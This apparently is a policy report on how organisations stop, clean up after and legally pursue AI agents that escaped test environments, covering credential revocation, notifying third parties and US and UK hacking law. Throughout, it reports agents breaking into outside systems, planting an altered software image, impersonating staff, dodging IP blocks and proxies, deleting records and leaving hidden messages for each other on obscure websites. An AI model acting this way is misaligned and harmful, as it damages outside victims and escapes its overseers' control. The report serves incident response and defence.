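Cleaning means finding and removing each thing the agent changed. It is quick and keeps other programs running, but it works only if responders find every change. Rebuilding means erasing the machine and reinstalling it from a trusted source. It takes longer, but responders don't have to find every change.

Whether to clean or rebuild a machine should depend mainly on how much control the agent had over it. If the agent used an ordinary account and the logs are on another machine, cleaning may be enough. If it had administrator rights, it could have altered the programs that list accounts and files, so if they find nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that the machine is safe. Rebuilding is safer in that case, or when responders can't tell how much control the agent had.

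Rebuilding a machine can bring back an agent's software if the replacement files are contaminated. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents planted an altered software image (a packaged copy of a program, from which a cluster starts new containers) in the package server's cache under the name of a trusted one. Any container started using that name would have run the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that one did, but a responder who rebuilt a machine from the cache could have installed the altered image. It is safer to get software from its original publisher and compare its fingerprint, a short number computed from the file, with the published one.

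An agent with full control of a machine can read the secrets of every other program on it, so the owners of those programs should replace the secrets and include the programs in the rebuild.

### When to lock or re-encrypt the weights

Locking stored weights means withdrawing almost everyone's permission to read them. An operator should do this if the agent, or any account it controlled, could have reached the weights, or if the operator needs to stop colleagues from restarting the model before the investigation ends. Locking is quick and reversible, but it doesn't stop a model already loaded into memory, so somebody still has to find and end the running copies.

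The operator needs to re-encrypt the file if the agent may have obtained the key that decrypts it. Many storage systems encrypt a file with one key and then encrypt that key with another. Replacing only the outer key takes little time, but doesn't protect the file from an agent that has the inner one. In that case the operator has to re-encrypt the whole file and destroy the old version, including its backups. None of this helps if the agent has already copied the weights to a machine elsewhere, which is a reason to lock them early.

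In July OpenAI locked the research model's weights and began changing their keys.

### Getting the computing power and money back

Cloud accounts have quotas, which limit how many machines they can rent. If an agent has filled the quota, authorised programs can't start until the owner removes the agent's machines. If the agent raised the quota, the owner should lower it to its original level, or the next intruder can rent just as many.

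Ending a program doesn't always end the charges, because cloud companies also bill for disks, reserved addresses and load balancers. The owner should copy anything needed as evidence before deleting these resources. An unexplained charge a week later suggests that some resource still exists.

If an agent rented 64 processors at $3 an hour each and nobody noticed for nine days, the bill would be $41,472. The cloud company did supply the machines, so it will normally charge the account holder, and any refund depends on the contract or on goodwill. There may be no extra bill if the agent diverts machines its operator already uses, as the Alibaba agent did when it mined cryptocurrency. The operator then loses training time, and can estimate how much only from records of what each processor was doing.

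### Testing that the access is gone

Lu proposes checking a shutdown with a verifier that is separate from the software that carried it out. The verifier looks for running programs, pending tasks and remaining permissions, using records that the agent can't change. In an emergency, this check comes after the stop to avoid delaying it.

The tester should try every credential the agent had, including sessions, tokens and machines enrolled in a private network, and check that each one is refused. A single refusal isn't enough, because cancellation can take time to spread. The tester must also try credentials only on systems it is authorised to test. OpenAI could test credentials for its own systems, but trying a stolen Hugging Face password would have been another unauthorised login, so it had to ask Hugging Face to confirm that the password no longer worked.

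Next, the tester compares the accounts, programs, scheduled jobs and network settings with a list from before the intrusion. It can be hard to know how far back that list must go. Agents first gained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server on 26 June, but OpenAI has traced the first file they wrote there to 20 April. A backup from early June would have contained no unauthorised administrators but might still have contained the agents' notes.

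The comparison should also use evidence from outside the machine. Guan and colleagues counted a takeover only when their worm's logs agreed with direct checks of the machines. They didn't rely on the logs alone because the worm could change its own code.

Responders need to search caches and backups for keys, tokens and the programs that make them. Agents got back into OpenAI's server through a cache on 19 July, six days after others had stolen its signing key.

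The last check is to leave decoy credentials in place and watch whether anything uses them. The length of the watch matters. If a surviving foothold would touch a decoy once every *k* days on average, at random times, the chance that it stays silent for *T* days is

*P*(silence) = *e*^(−*T*/*k*)

With *k* = 3, a foothold would stay silent for two weeks only 0.9% of the time, so that much silence could lower a 20% suspicion that one remained to about 0.2%. With *k* = 30, it would stay silent 63% of the time, and the suspicion would fall only to about 14%. A monthly job runs on a fixed schedule rather than at random, so the watch should last longer than the longest interval the agent could have scheduled. No reasonable watch would last as long as the one-year tokens that OpenAI's server issued on 9 July, so the owner has to cancel such tokens whether or not anybody uses them.

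A system may also show no unauthorised activity only because its agents are off. OpenAI's rebuilt server seemed secure in July until new agents started work. Operators should therefore check the environment's settings and saved files, then begin the restart with a few closely watched agents. OpenAI's later approach was closer to this. It decided on restarts one workload at a time, required network restrictions, monitoring and review for each, and didn't automatically approve even its lower-risk hacking tests.

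### How fast organisations can stop an agent

OpenAI is developing tools to let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task. Responders would be able to stop a test that encourages break-ins, whichever model is running it, or stop a misbehaving model in every test.

The tools will depend on accurate labels. Halting agents by type would miss any model version that nobody had labelled correctly, and OpenAI's list of running models was incomplete in July. It might also miss programs that agents created for themselves, like the six that responders ended on 20 July, because these don't start as evaluations. Responders would also have to search everything running on the machines.

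Nobody seems to have published a timed drill of stopping an AI agent, so the evidence comes from real incidents at one company. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and on 20 September it took about two and a half hours to stop a run by hand. OpenAI apparently spent most of that time working out what was happening and who should act, which faster tools wouldn't shorten much.

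A useful drill would include those delays. The organisation could run a harmless agent that starts two sub-agents, schedules a job for the following night and opens a test account, then raise an alarm without telling the people on call beforehand. It would record when the loop stopped, when the last program ended and when every credential had stopped working. The drill should continue past the following night, because otherwise a team that missed the scheduled job would record a success.

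## Cutting off an agent through other companies

If an agent has reached another company's systems, its operator has to ask that company to close the agent's accounts and delete its programs there. A victim has to find somebody who can stop the agent. Either may have to write to several companies, which can delay unless a law or court order sets a deadline.

### Steps for the operator

Suppose the online shop's agent finds a supplier's password on a public web page and uses it to log in to the supplier's stock system. The shop should take these steps:

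1. Stop the agent, along with any other agent that may have the password. The shop needs nobody's permission for this.
2. List every outside system the agent reached, using network records as well as transcripts.
3. Contact the supplier's security staff. Many websites publish an address for them in a file called security.txt, which follows a 2022 internet standard. If there is no such file, the shop should telephone.
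4. Send what the supplier needs to find the access in its own logs: the network addresses the agent used, the times in UTC, the account name, a fingerprint of the credential, and an account of what the agent did and left behind.
5. Ask the supplier to cancel the credential, end its sessions, look for accounts and programs the agent created, keep the logs, and confirm when it has finished.
6. Write separately to any other company whose service the agent used, such as a host that rented it a machine.

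The first message to the supplier should go out before the investigation is complete, since the supplier can start searching with one address and one time. It should also include whether the agent has stopped and the phone number of someone who will answer at night.

A credential can have a fingerprint, just as a file can. If the credential is long and random, nobody can practically recover it from its fingerprint, so the shop can identify a key without emailing a working copy. Both companies have to compute the fingerprint in the same way from exactly the same characters, because a stray space changes the result. Fingerprints are unsafe for ordinary passwords, which an outsider could find by guessing, so it is better to name the account instead. Matching credentials helped OpenAI and Hugging Face discover in July that they were investigating the same agents.

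Listing the outside systems can take most of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that OpenAI's agents had used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts, two of them read-only, on four other services, which meant dealing with four more companies. The list should also include activity short of a break-in. Willison (2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website.

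The AI Security Institute's own agents made fake profiles and misused GitHub. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute notified GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had broken its terms. The clean-up included removing what the agents had left behind and telling the affected users.

If the supplier doesn't answer, the shop can write to the company that hosts the supplier's website, which has a billing contact for the supplier. It can also ask the national computer emergency response team, a public body that passes on warnings of this kind. If a third company issued the credential, that company may be able to cancel it without the supplier. GitHub already reports tokens it finds in public code to the services that issued them. The shop shouldn't log in with the password again to tidy up.

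Small victims are quite likely not to reply. The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a Reuters report, describes obscure websites where OpenAI's agents left messages for each other between May and July. They included a chemistry wiki that a schoolteacher set up in 2008 and a twenty-year-old hobby site about text-editing software. Reuters wrote to the owners, and none of them replied.

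### Steps for the victim

The supplier sees the same events differently. Its logs contain a login from an unfamiliar address, and it has never heard of the shop's agent. After locking the intruder out and saving its logs, it should:

1. Look up who holds the address. Public registers give the owner of each block of internet addresses and usually a contact for reporting abuse.
2. Send that owner the address, the port number and the exact time with its time zone, plus a few lines from the log.
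3. Ask the owner to stop the workload, preserve its disk and logs, and forward the notice to the customer.
4. Report any accounts the intruder used to the companies that provide them.
5. Send a model provider the fingerprint of any of its API keys found among the intruder's files.
6. Warn any other company whose credentials turn up there.

The time has to be exact because a cloud host may give an IP address to another customer within minutes. Many customers can also share one address, so the port number helps the host tell them apart. The host will often refuse to name its customer without a legal order, but it can pass on a message.

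An IP address identifies the owner of a machine or network, who may be several steps removed from the agent's operator. Investigators traced some of the message-board activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which The Standard notes OpenAI sometimes uses. That was a good reason to write to Microsoft, but weak evidence against OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Modal machine the July agents used to attack Hugging Face was tied to CyberGym, the project behind the test they were taking, so Modal's customer was another victim. A host in Modal's position has to find out both who was paying for the machine and who was connecting to it.

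Services that fetch web pages for other people add another step. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had sent requests through a page-saving feature of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. A website that received such a request would normally record the archive's address. The archive could block the requests, and might have kept records of where they came from. Two of the hacking attempts they describe were rudimentary, and both failed. They found no case of the agents obtaining anything that wasn't already public.

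When a host ignores a notice, the victim can contact the network company that connects the host to the internet, and the national response team. Until someone acts, the victim has to defend itself. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator of DSeWiki, a German-language wiki, found the agents' messages in June and started deleting them, but the agents then made backup pages. Suspending all editing would probably have worked better, though it would also have shut out the human contributors.

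### Forty agents on Epoch AI's website

Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI were in these two positions on 20 October 2026, when about 40 of Trajectory Labs' agents probed Epoch's website. Epoch noticed the probing before anyone told it. It opened an "agent hotline" through which the agents could message its staff.

In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to an address that Epoch had set up as a test, and 487 messages through the hotline, according to andreyex.ru. That is about five requests a minute from each agent. They also tried more than 200 times to access the evaluation logs of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and attempted SQL injection, which means inserting database commands into a web request. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events involving Trajectory Labs that month and says no private data was accessed.

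The hotline was a clever way to learn what the agents wanted, but a less reliable way to find out who was running them, because some posed as Epoch employees, or as engineers and auditors who needed the results. Epoch learned who was running them from the operator, Trajectory Labs. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs discovered the activity while reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

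Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a hosted Google model, with the safeguards in Google's interface switched on. Epoch could not confirm which model it was, so before the operator came forward, it had no firm basis for asking Google in particular to cut the agents off. If Trajectory Labs is right, Google's automatic safeguards didn't stop the agents either.

The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents connected to the real one by its numerical address. Blocking the addresses they had used failed because one agent switched to another address. Trajectory Labs then set up a proxy, an intermediate server that refused direct connections to Epoch, but one agent read the site's public pages through an outside page-reading service. *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* (Tom's Hardware France) reports that Trajectory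 Labs has acknowledged mistakes, including running the first experiment without Epoch's permission.

From 26 October Epoch took part in further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. They sent it more than 65,000 requests, with more SQL injection and more impersonation, but Epoch's consent makes that figure a poor measure of unauthorised access. Trajectory Labs later moved the agents to environments with no internet connection, where they disabled a fake network control in all three completed runs. It suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*

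The notice to Epoch came quickly and led to an agreement within days, but the agents returned because Trajectory Labs restarted them with a route to the internet. Before the operator restarts anything, a victim that receives such a notice should ask what has changed.

### What each intermediary can do, and how quickly

Few of these companies publish response times, so the speeds below are rough.

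| Company | What to send | What it can do | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Fingerprint of an API key, or distinctive text with times | Refuse requests, close the account | Minutes, once it has identified the account |
| Cloud host | Address, port, time | Suspend the machine, preserve its disk | Minutes to act, but perhaps a day or more to decide |
| Code or package registry | Account name, package and version | Remove the package, close the account | Often hours |
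| Domain registrar | Domain name and evidence of abuse | Suspend the name | Hours to days |
| Bank or card company | Account or card, amount, time | Block a card, try to hold a transfer | Minutes for a card; uncertain for a transfer |
| Stablecoin issuer | Wallet address and transactions | Freeze its own coins | Minutes to hours, or longer if it wants a legal order |

A model provider's main difficulty is finding the right customer. If the victim has no API key to give it, the provider may be able to search recent requests for unusual text, such as the names of the victim's private files. Investigators linked the message-board sites similarly, by matching strings left on the German wiki to identical strings elsewhere. Providers often delete requests after about a month, so the search has to happen soon, and they keep none for some business customers. If the agent bought access through a reseller,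 the provider may see only the reseller's account.

Cloud hosts have good reason to hesitate before acting on a complaint, since the machine may belong to an innocent customer whose account an agent has taken over. AWS tells customers that it may block their resources or suspend their account if they don't answer an abuse notice within 24 hours. Agents could make about 290,000 requests in that time at the rate they contacted Epoch on 20 October. Cutting the machine's network connection but leaving its disk intact would be a sensible compromise, because the host can reverse it if the complaint is wrong.

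Package registries are among the quicker intermediaries. PyPI, the main public registry for Python, can quarantine a project so that nobody can install it while administrators investigate. PyPI reported that in 2025 it dealt with about two-thirds of malware reports within four hours and more than 90% within a day.

Removing a package from a registry doesn't remove the copies that people have already installed. During a test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and it ran on 15 systems that somebody then had to find. PyPI's public download statistics don't include users' addresses, so the operator may be better placed to trace affected systems if the package contacted a server that the agent controlled. The operator should give the registry any addresses it has and the exact package name and version.

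A domain registrar is a company that registers website names for customers. Since April 2024, ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, has required registrars to act promptly on well-evidenced reports of malware, phishing and similar abuse, but it sets no fixed deadline. After a registrar suspends a name, some computers will still find the site for a while because they have stored its numerical address. Suspension also does little against an agent that can use the numerical address directly, as some of Trajectory Labs' agents did.

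A bank can block a card almost at once, but recovering a completed transfer depends on reaching the receiving bank before the money moves on. In 2024 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers got them to freeze about two-thirds of the $848 million at stake in its cases. Those cases involved human fraudsters. An agent could move money faster than most of them, though it would still need accounts to receive the money.

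A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The companies behind the two largest, Tether and Circle, can freeze coins in a particular wallet, even though they don't hold its keys. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this. Tether often freezes coins when police ask, while Circle generally waits until the law requires it. Freezes can also be slow. AMLBot, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, reported in 2025 that 44 minutes had passed between the two steps of one Tether freeze, and that holders had moved about $78 million during such gaps since 2017.

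All these companies also have to guard against false notices. Agents posed as Epoch's staff, and others made fake profiles during the British institute's tests, so an agent could presumably pose as a victim and ask a host to shut down somebody else's server, or ask for its own account back. A company that receives a notice should call the sender back on a number it found independently before doing anything hard to reverse.

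### How late the notices came

Trajectory Labs told Epoch within about a day. Other notices took far longer.

| Case | Activity | Who was told, and when | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs' agents on Epoch's website | 20 October | Epoch, the next morning | About a day |
| OpenAI's agent on Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Agents on a US Education Department website | 17 June | The department, 25 September | 100 days |
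| Google's Gemini on three companies' websites | May | The public, September | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a third party's system | January | The public, 9 September | More than 7 months |

The last two intervals run to public disclosure, and the victims may have heard earlier.

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered its agent's access to the portal in August, so 44 to 74 of the 84 days passed before it knew. It then took 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on OpenAI's own procedures.

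The operator in the Education Department's case has still not come forward. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026) reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to the department's site while looking for school statistics. Transluce, the research lab that published the findings of Cable and colleagues, notified the department. Transluce says the tactics fit earlier activity attributed to OpenAI, but it does not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. The department found no evidence that its services were affected.

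Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. One test was the source of the PyPI package. In another, according to Hindustan Times, Opus 4.7 was meant to target an invented company but broke into a real one with a similar name, copied users' data and deleted records. A victim may be able to restore deleted records from a backup, but only if it learns of the deletion while it still has the backup.

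Anthropic's first review of its records missed a fourth case. *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in January an early version of Opus 4.6 made its own task unsolvable by giving its target the wrong address. It then looked for other ways to reach the target and got into a real system. An operator that has sent its notices should tell the recipients that it may find more cases.

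Several of these cases came from tests by Irregular, which works for more than one AI developer. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the invented company name happened to match a real domain. The Record reports that an OpenAI model compromised a website with the same name as its target in one of Irregular's tests. A testing firm that finds such a mistake needs to tell every developer that ran the test, because each may have sent agents to the same outsider's website. Using web addresses ending in ".test" would avoid the problem, since nobody can register them.

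Google thought its own case didn't call for disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that Gemini guessed passwords for websites it took to be part of an Irregular test, stopped in all three instances, and was not misaligned. Even if Google is right about the model, other agents could guess the same passwords, so the owner of each website needed to know.

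Some companies may also fear that sharing details will expose them to lawsuits. A 2015 US law gives specific protections to companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that it was due to lapse in early December 2026.

### Identifying customers and agents

A notice would travel faster if the cloud host knew who its customer was. Many hosts ask for little more than an email address and a payment card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. No final rule seems to have followed.

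Even a final rule would not have covered American customers, and identity checks don't help much when an agent takes over a legitimate customer's machine, as the July agents did at Modal.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checking only customers who use very large amounts of computing power, which would spare most customers the cost and loss of privacy. The scheme is better suited to overseeing the training of powerful models than to pursuing agents, because an agent that uses a hosted model can run its harness on a small, cheap machine, far below any threshold for checks.

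Checking every customer would catch more cases but cost more. Small hosts would have to pay for verification that large ones can automate, and some of their customers would move to countries without the rule. Copies of passports would also attract thieves, and some journalists and dissidents have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. If the aim is to send notices, a host could get much of the benefit by requiring an emergency contact and testing once a year that somebody answers.

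Other proposals would identify the agent itself. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as who is responsible for it. The supplier in the earlier example could then use the identifier in its logs to look up the shop's agent.

Part of this already exists for web traffic. A program can sign each request with a secret key, and the website can check the signature against information the operator has published. In 2025, OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, started work on a common method. Signing requests is not yet general practice, and in August 2026 Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps.

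An agent trying to hide will leave its signature out. Signatures would still have helped in a case like Gemini's, where by Google's account the model thought it was allowed in and so had no reason to hide. Websites could also restrict automated visitors that don't sign, but that would hurt hobbyists and researchers whose harmless programs have no registered key, and it would give a lot of power to whoever decides which keys to trust.

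A permanent identifier also lets websites link an agent's visits and learn about the person it works for. An operator could avoid this by changing the identifier for every task and keeping a private record of which agent had which one. The victim would then depend on the operator to answer its questions, and on the website having recorded the identifier. A twenty-year-old hobby site with no active administrator is unlikely to have recorded it.

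## Laws, court orders and warrants

Every legal tool against an AI agent acts on a person, a company or a machine. The agent isn't a legal person, so a court can't order it to stop, and nobody can sue, fine or jail it. A cloud host can suspend the customer who rents a server, a victim can sue the operator, and a government can seize the server.

### Suspending an account under contract

Cloud hosts and account providers rarely need a court order to cut off an agent, because their customers have agreed to terms that usually ban attacks on other people's systems and let the provider suspend an account that breaks the ban. A host that receives a convincing notice can therefore act at once, and the terms help protect it if the customer later complains about lost business. The terms still apply when an agent uses a stolen account, because the account's real owner agreed to them.

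In September 2026, Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use to block a commercial agent, Meta's assistant Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon first asked Meta to stop Muse from shopping on Amazon's website for users. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Users saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords.

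The contract gave Amazon a reason to block the agent, but Amazon still had to recognise it first. Amazon's terms also bind only those who accepted them, and apply only to its own service. The online shop could go further by agreeing in advance with its cloud host and main suppliers that each will disable a reported credential within an hour, a deadline that no general law sets.

### What "without authorization" means

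A victim that wants compensation or a binding order has to go to court. In the United States, the usual basis for a suit is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. Victims most often use the part that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information. A victim that has lost at least $5,000 within a year can sue. The cost of investigating and repairing the damage counts towards that sum, so a company that had to rebuild servers will easily reach it.

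The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that his job allowed him to use. The court held that he had not broken the Act, because the database was open to him, whatever his reason for using it. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* calls this a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which liability depends on whether the system was open to the person who used it.

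The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a poor remedy when an agent has been given too much permission. The Act covers logging in with a stolen password, but probably not misusing a valid credential that the operator supplied. In the second case, the operator can simply withdraw the permission.

In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain unauthorised access to a program or data. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control such access and doesn't have consent from someone who is. The prosecution must also prove that the person knew the access was unauthorised. The Act gives victims no right to sue, so a British company would have to sue on another ground, such as breach of confidence. English courts can grant injunctions against "persons unknown", which helps a victim that hasn't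 yet identified the agent's operator.

### Intent when nobody chose the act

Liability under both Acts depends on what a person intended or knew, which is difficult to prove when an agent chose the target. In July, OpenAI told its agents to attack test systems, but nobody seems to have told them to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor could easily show that the access was unauthorised, but would struggle to identify anyone at OpenAI who intended it.

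The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act both contain offences of recklessly causing damage, but recklessness about the damage isn't enough to convict. An American prosecutor must also prove that somebody intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, and a British prosecutor must prove that somebody knew the act was unauthorised. Bruce Schneier has asked why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI, and these requirements are probably a large part of the answer.

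A US executive order of June 2026 reflects the same assumption. *The Law of Stop* points out that the order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. That wording fits a criminal using an agent much better than a company that lost control of one.

If an operator's staff learn that an agent is inside someone else's system and let it continue, a court could more easily find that the company intended the access from then on. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. A victim should therefore send the operator a dated notice plainly refusing permission. The notice may get the agent switched off, and if the operator does nothing, ignorance becomes a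 much weaker defence.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on agents and the CFAA began in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

Before Perplexity launched its Comet browser, Amazon told the chief executive that Perplexity's products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated the refusal after the launch. Comet also didn't send the short label that would have identified it to Amazon as an agent, so Amazon couldn't easily block it.

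In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its AI assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that an agent banned by a site may be breaking the law if it enters an account there, even with the account holder's permission. That reasoning would have given site owners a strong legal means of keeping agents out.

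On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoning that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the judges classed the assistant as a tool that the user runs on their own machine to access Amazon. Perplexity's servers send instructions to the assistant but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

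The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. Where a criminal law is ambiguous, American courts choose the reading that favours the accused, and they apply that reading in civil cases too.

The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on who had accessed the computers, so it did not settle whether the site owner's refusal overrides the user's permission. The March reasoning on that point remains untested, though it no longer supports an order against anyone. The ruling is also limited to the facts before the court and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways.

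Amazon then asked the full appeals court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court let the ruling stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which Constantin describes as relying more on contract law than on hacking law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

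*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge thought at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). More than a year after Amazon sued, neither side has won, and Amazon has no order keeping Comet out.

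The ruling would help an operator in OpenAI's position less than it helped Perplexity. The July agents ran on OpenAI's infrastructure and had no customer directing them, so OpenAI couldn't say that a user had accessed Hugging Face. But the judges left open whether a company might control an agent closely enough to enter a computer through it. An operator could reply that it had lost control of the agent, and that defence might succeed. On that reasoning, the less control an operator had over its agent, the weaker the CFAA case against it would be.

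### Claims that don't depend on intent

A victim who can't prove that anyone meant to break in can still sue for negligence by showing that the operator failed to take reasonable care. Some lawyers would go further and make the operator strictly liable, so that it pays for the harm however careful it was. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability as an open question, and warn that it could discourage companies from using agents at all if they can't manage or insure the risk.

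California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices, and public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

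California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are company-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

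California seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, could produce a far larger total. The injunction matters more, because a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its tests or to keep a working means of stopping them, and could punish the company for contempt if it disobeyed. Such an order would affect future agents much more than any agent running today.

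A victim can also get a court order that affects a running program without knowing who operates it. In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unnamed operators of Waledac, a botnet (a network of infected computers under one controller). The court ordered the company that runs the .com registry to cut off 277 domain names before the defendants had heard of the case. The same approach could work against an agent that depends on particular domains, because the order goes to a company that can carry it out.

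### Seizures and remote searches

Governments can seize a domain or a server with a court order. An American judge can order the seizure of any .com name, wherever its owner lives, because an American company runs the registry. To seize a server, police need an order from a judge with authority over its location, or cooperation from the country where it is located. Seizure works well against a machine that the agent depends on, but it is clumsy when the agent's software is spread across machines belonging to hundreds of innocent owners.

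The United States has a special warrant for that situation. A magistrate judge can normally authorise searches only within the judge's own district. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the federal criminal procedure rules has also allowed a judge to approve remote searches of computers elsewhere if somebody has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers in five or more districts.

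The FBI used the second power to delete PlugX, a program that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to control other people's Windows computers. This version spread through USB sticks and contacted a single fixed internet address for instructions. French police had gained access to the server at that address, so they could send commands to every copy that contacted it, including PlugX's built-in command to delete itself.

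The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, an FBI agent's sworn statement for the ninth warrant, sets out the procedure:

1. An infected computer contacts the server.
2. The FBI, working through the French police, asks the computer for its internet address, to check that it is in the United States.
3. If it is, the server sends the command to self-delete.
4. PlugX removes its files and the settings that start it automatically, stops running, and erases its own program.

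The warrant allowed the FBI to do this at any hour for 14 days, but not to copy the contents of any computer or change anything except PlugX. The FBI said it had tested the command and confirmed that it didn't affect legitimate files.

The judge did not require the FBI to tell owners beforehand. The FBI argued that early publicity would give the hackers time to change PlugX, and asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025. It would then send a copy of the warrant to each owner's internet provider, ask the provider to pass it on, and publish a notice on its website. An owner whose computer the FBI cleaned in the first days may have waited more than four months to find out.

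The first warrant dates from 28 August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. In those 128 days the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. That is about 33 a day. According to the affidavit, at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. A single computer can use many addresses over a year, so these figures can't be used to calculate a success rate.

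The operation depended on PlugX contacting a fixed address, the police controlling that address, and the program deleting itself on command. These conditions might not hold for an AI agent. An agent that had copied itself onto rented servers might have no central address, or could change the one it had. The FBI would then need to find each machine and a safe way to remove the software from it. Deleting the program would also leave any stolen passwords and other means of access working, so each owner would still have to revoke them.

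The warrant might also be harder to get. The five-district power applies to investigations of particular crimes under the CFAA, and each requires that a person intended the damage or the access. In the PlugX affidavit, the FBI could point to a group of hackers. If an operator admitted at once that its agent had spread by accident, a judge might ask what crime the FBI was investigating. Early in a case, investigators could fairly say they didn't yet know whether a human was involved. No court seems to have decided the question, and Congress could settle it with a short amendment covering software nobody intended to release.

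### Why a victim may not go in and remove the agent

If the supplier from the earlier example traced an intruding agent to a rented server, its staff would in most cases break the law by entering the server and deleting the agent. The CFAA exempts authorised law-enforcement work, but it has no exception for a victim chasing an intruder. The server belongs to someone else, and the agent's trespass doesn't give the supplier permission to enter it.

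If the server's owner consents, the supplier's access is authorised and therefore lawful. Hugging Face recovered logs from the outside machine that the July agents were using. Any company that wants to do the same should first get written permission from someone entitled to give it.

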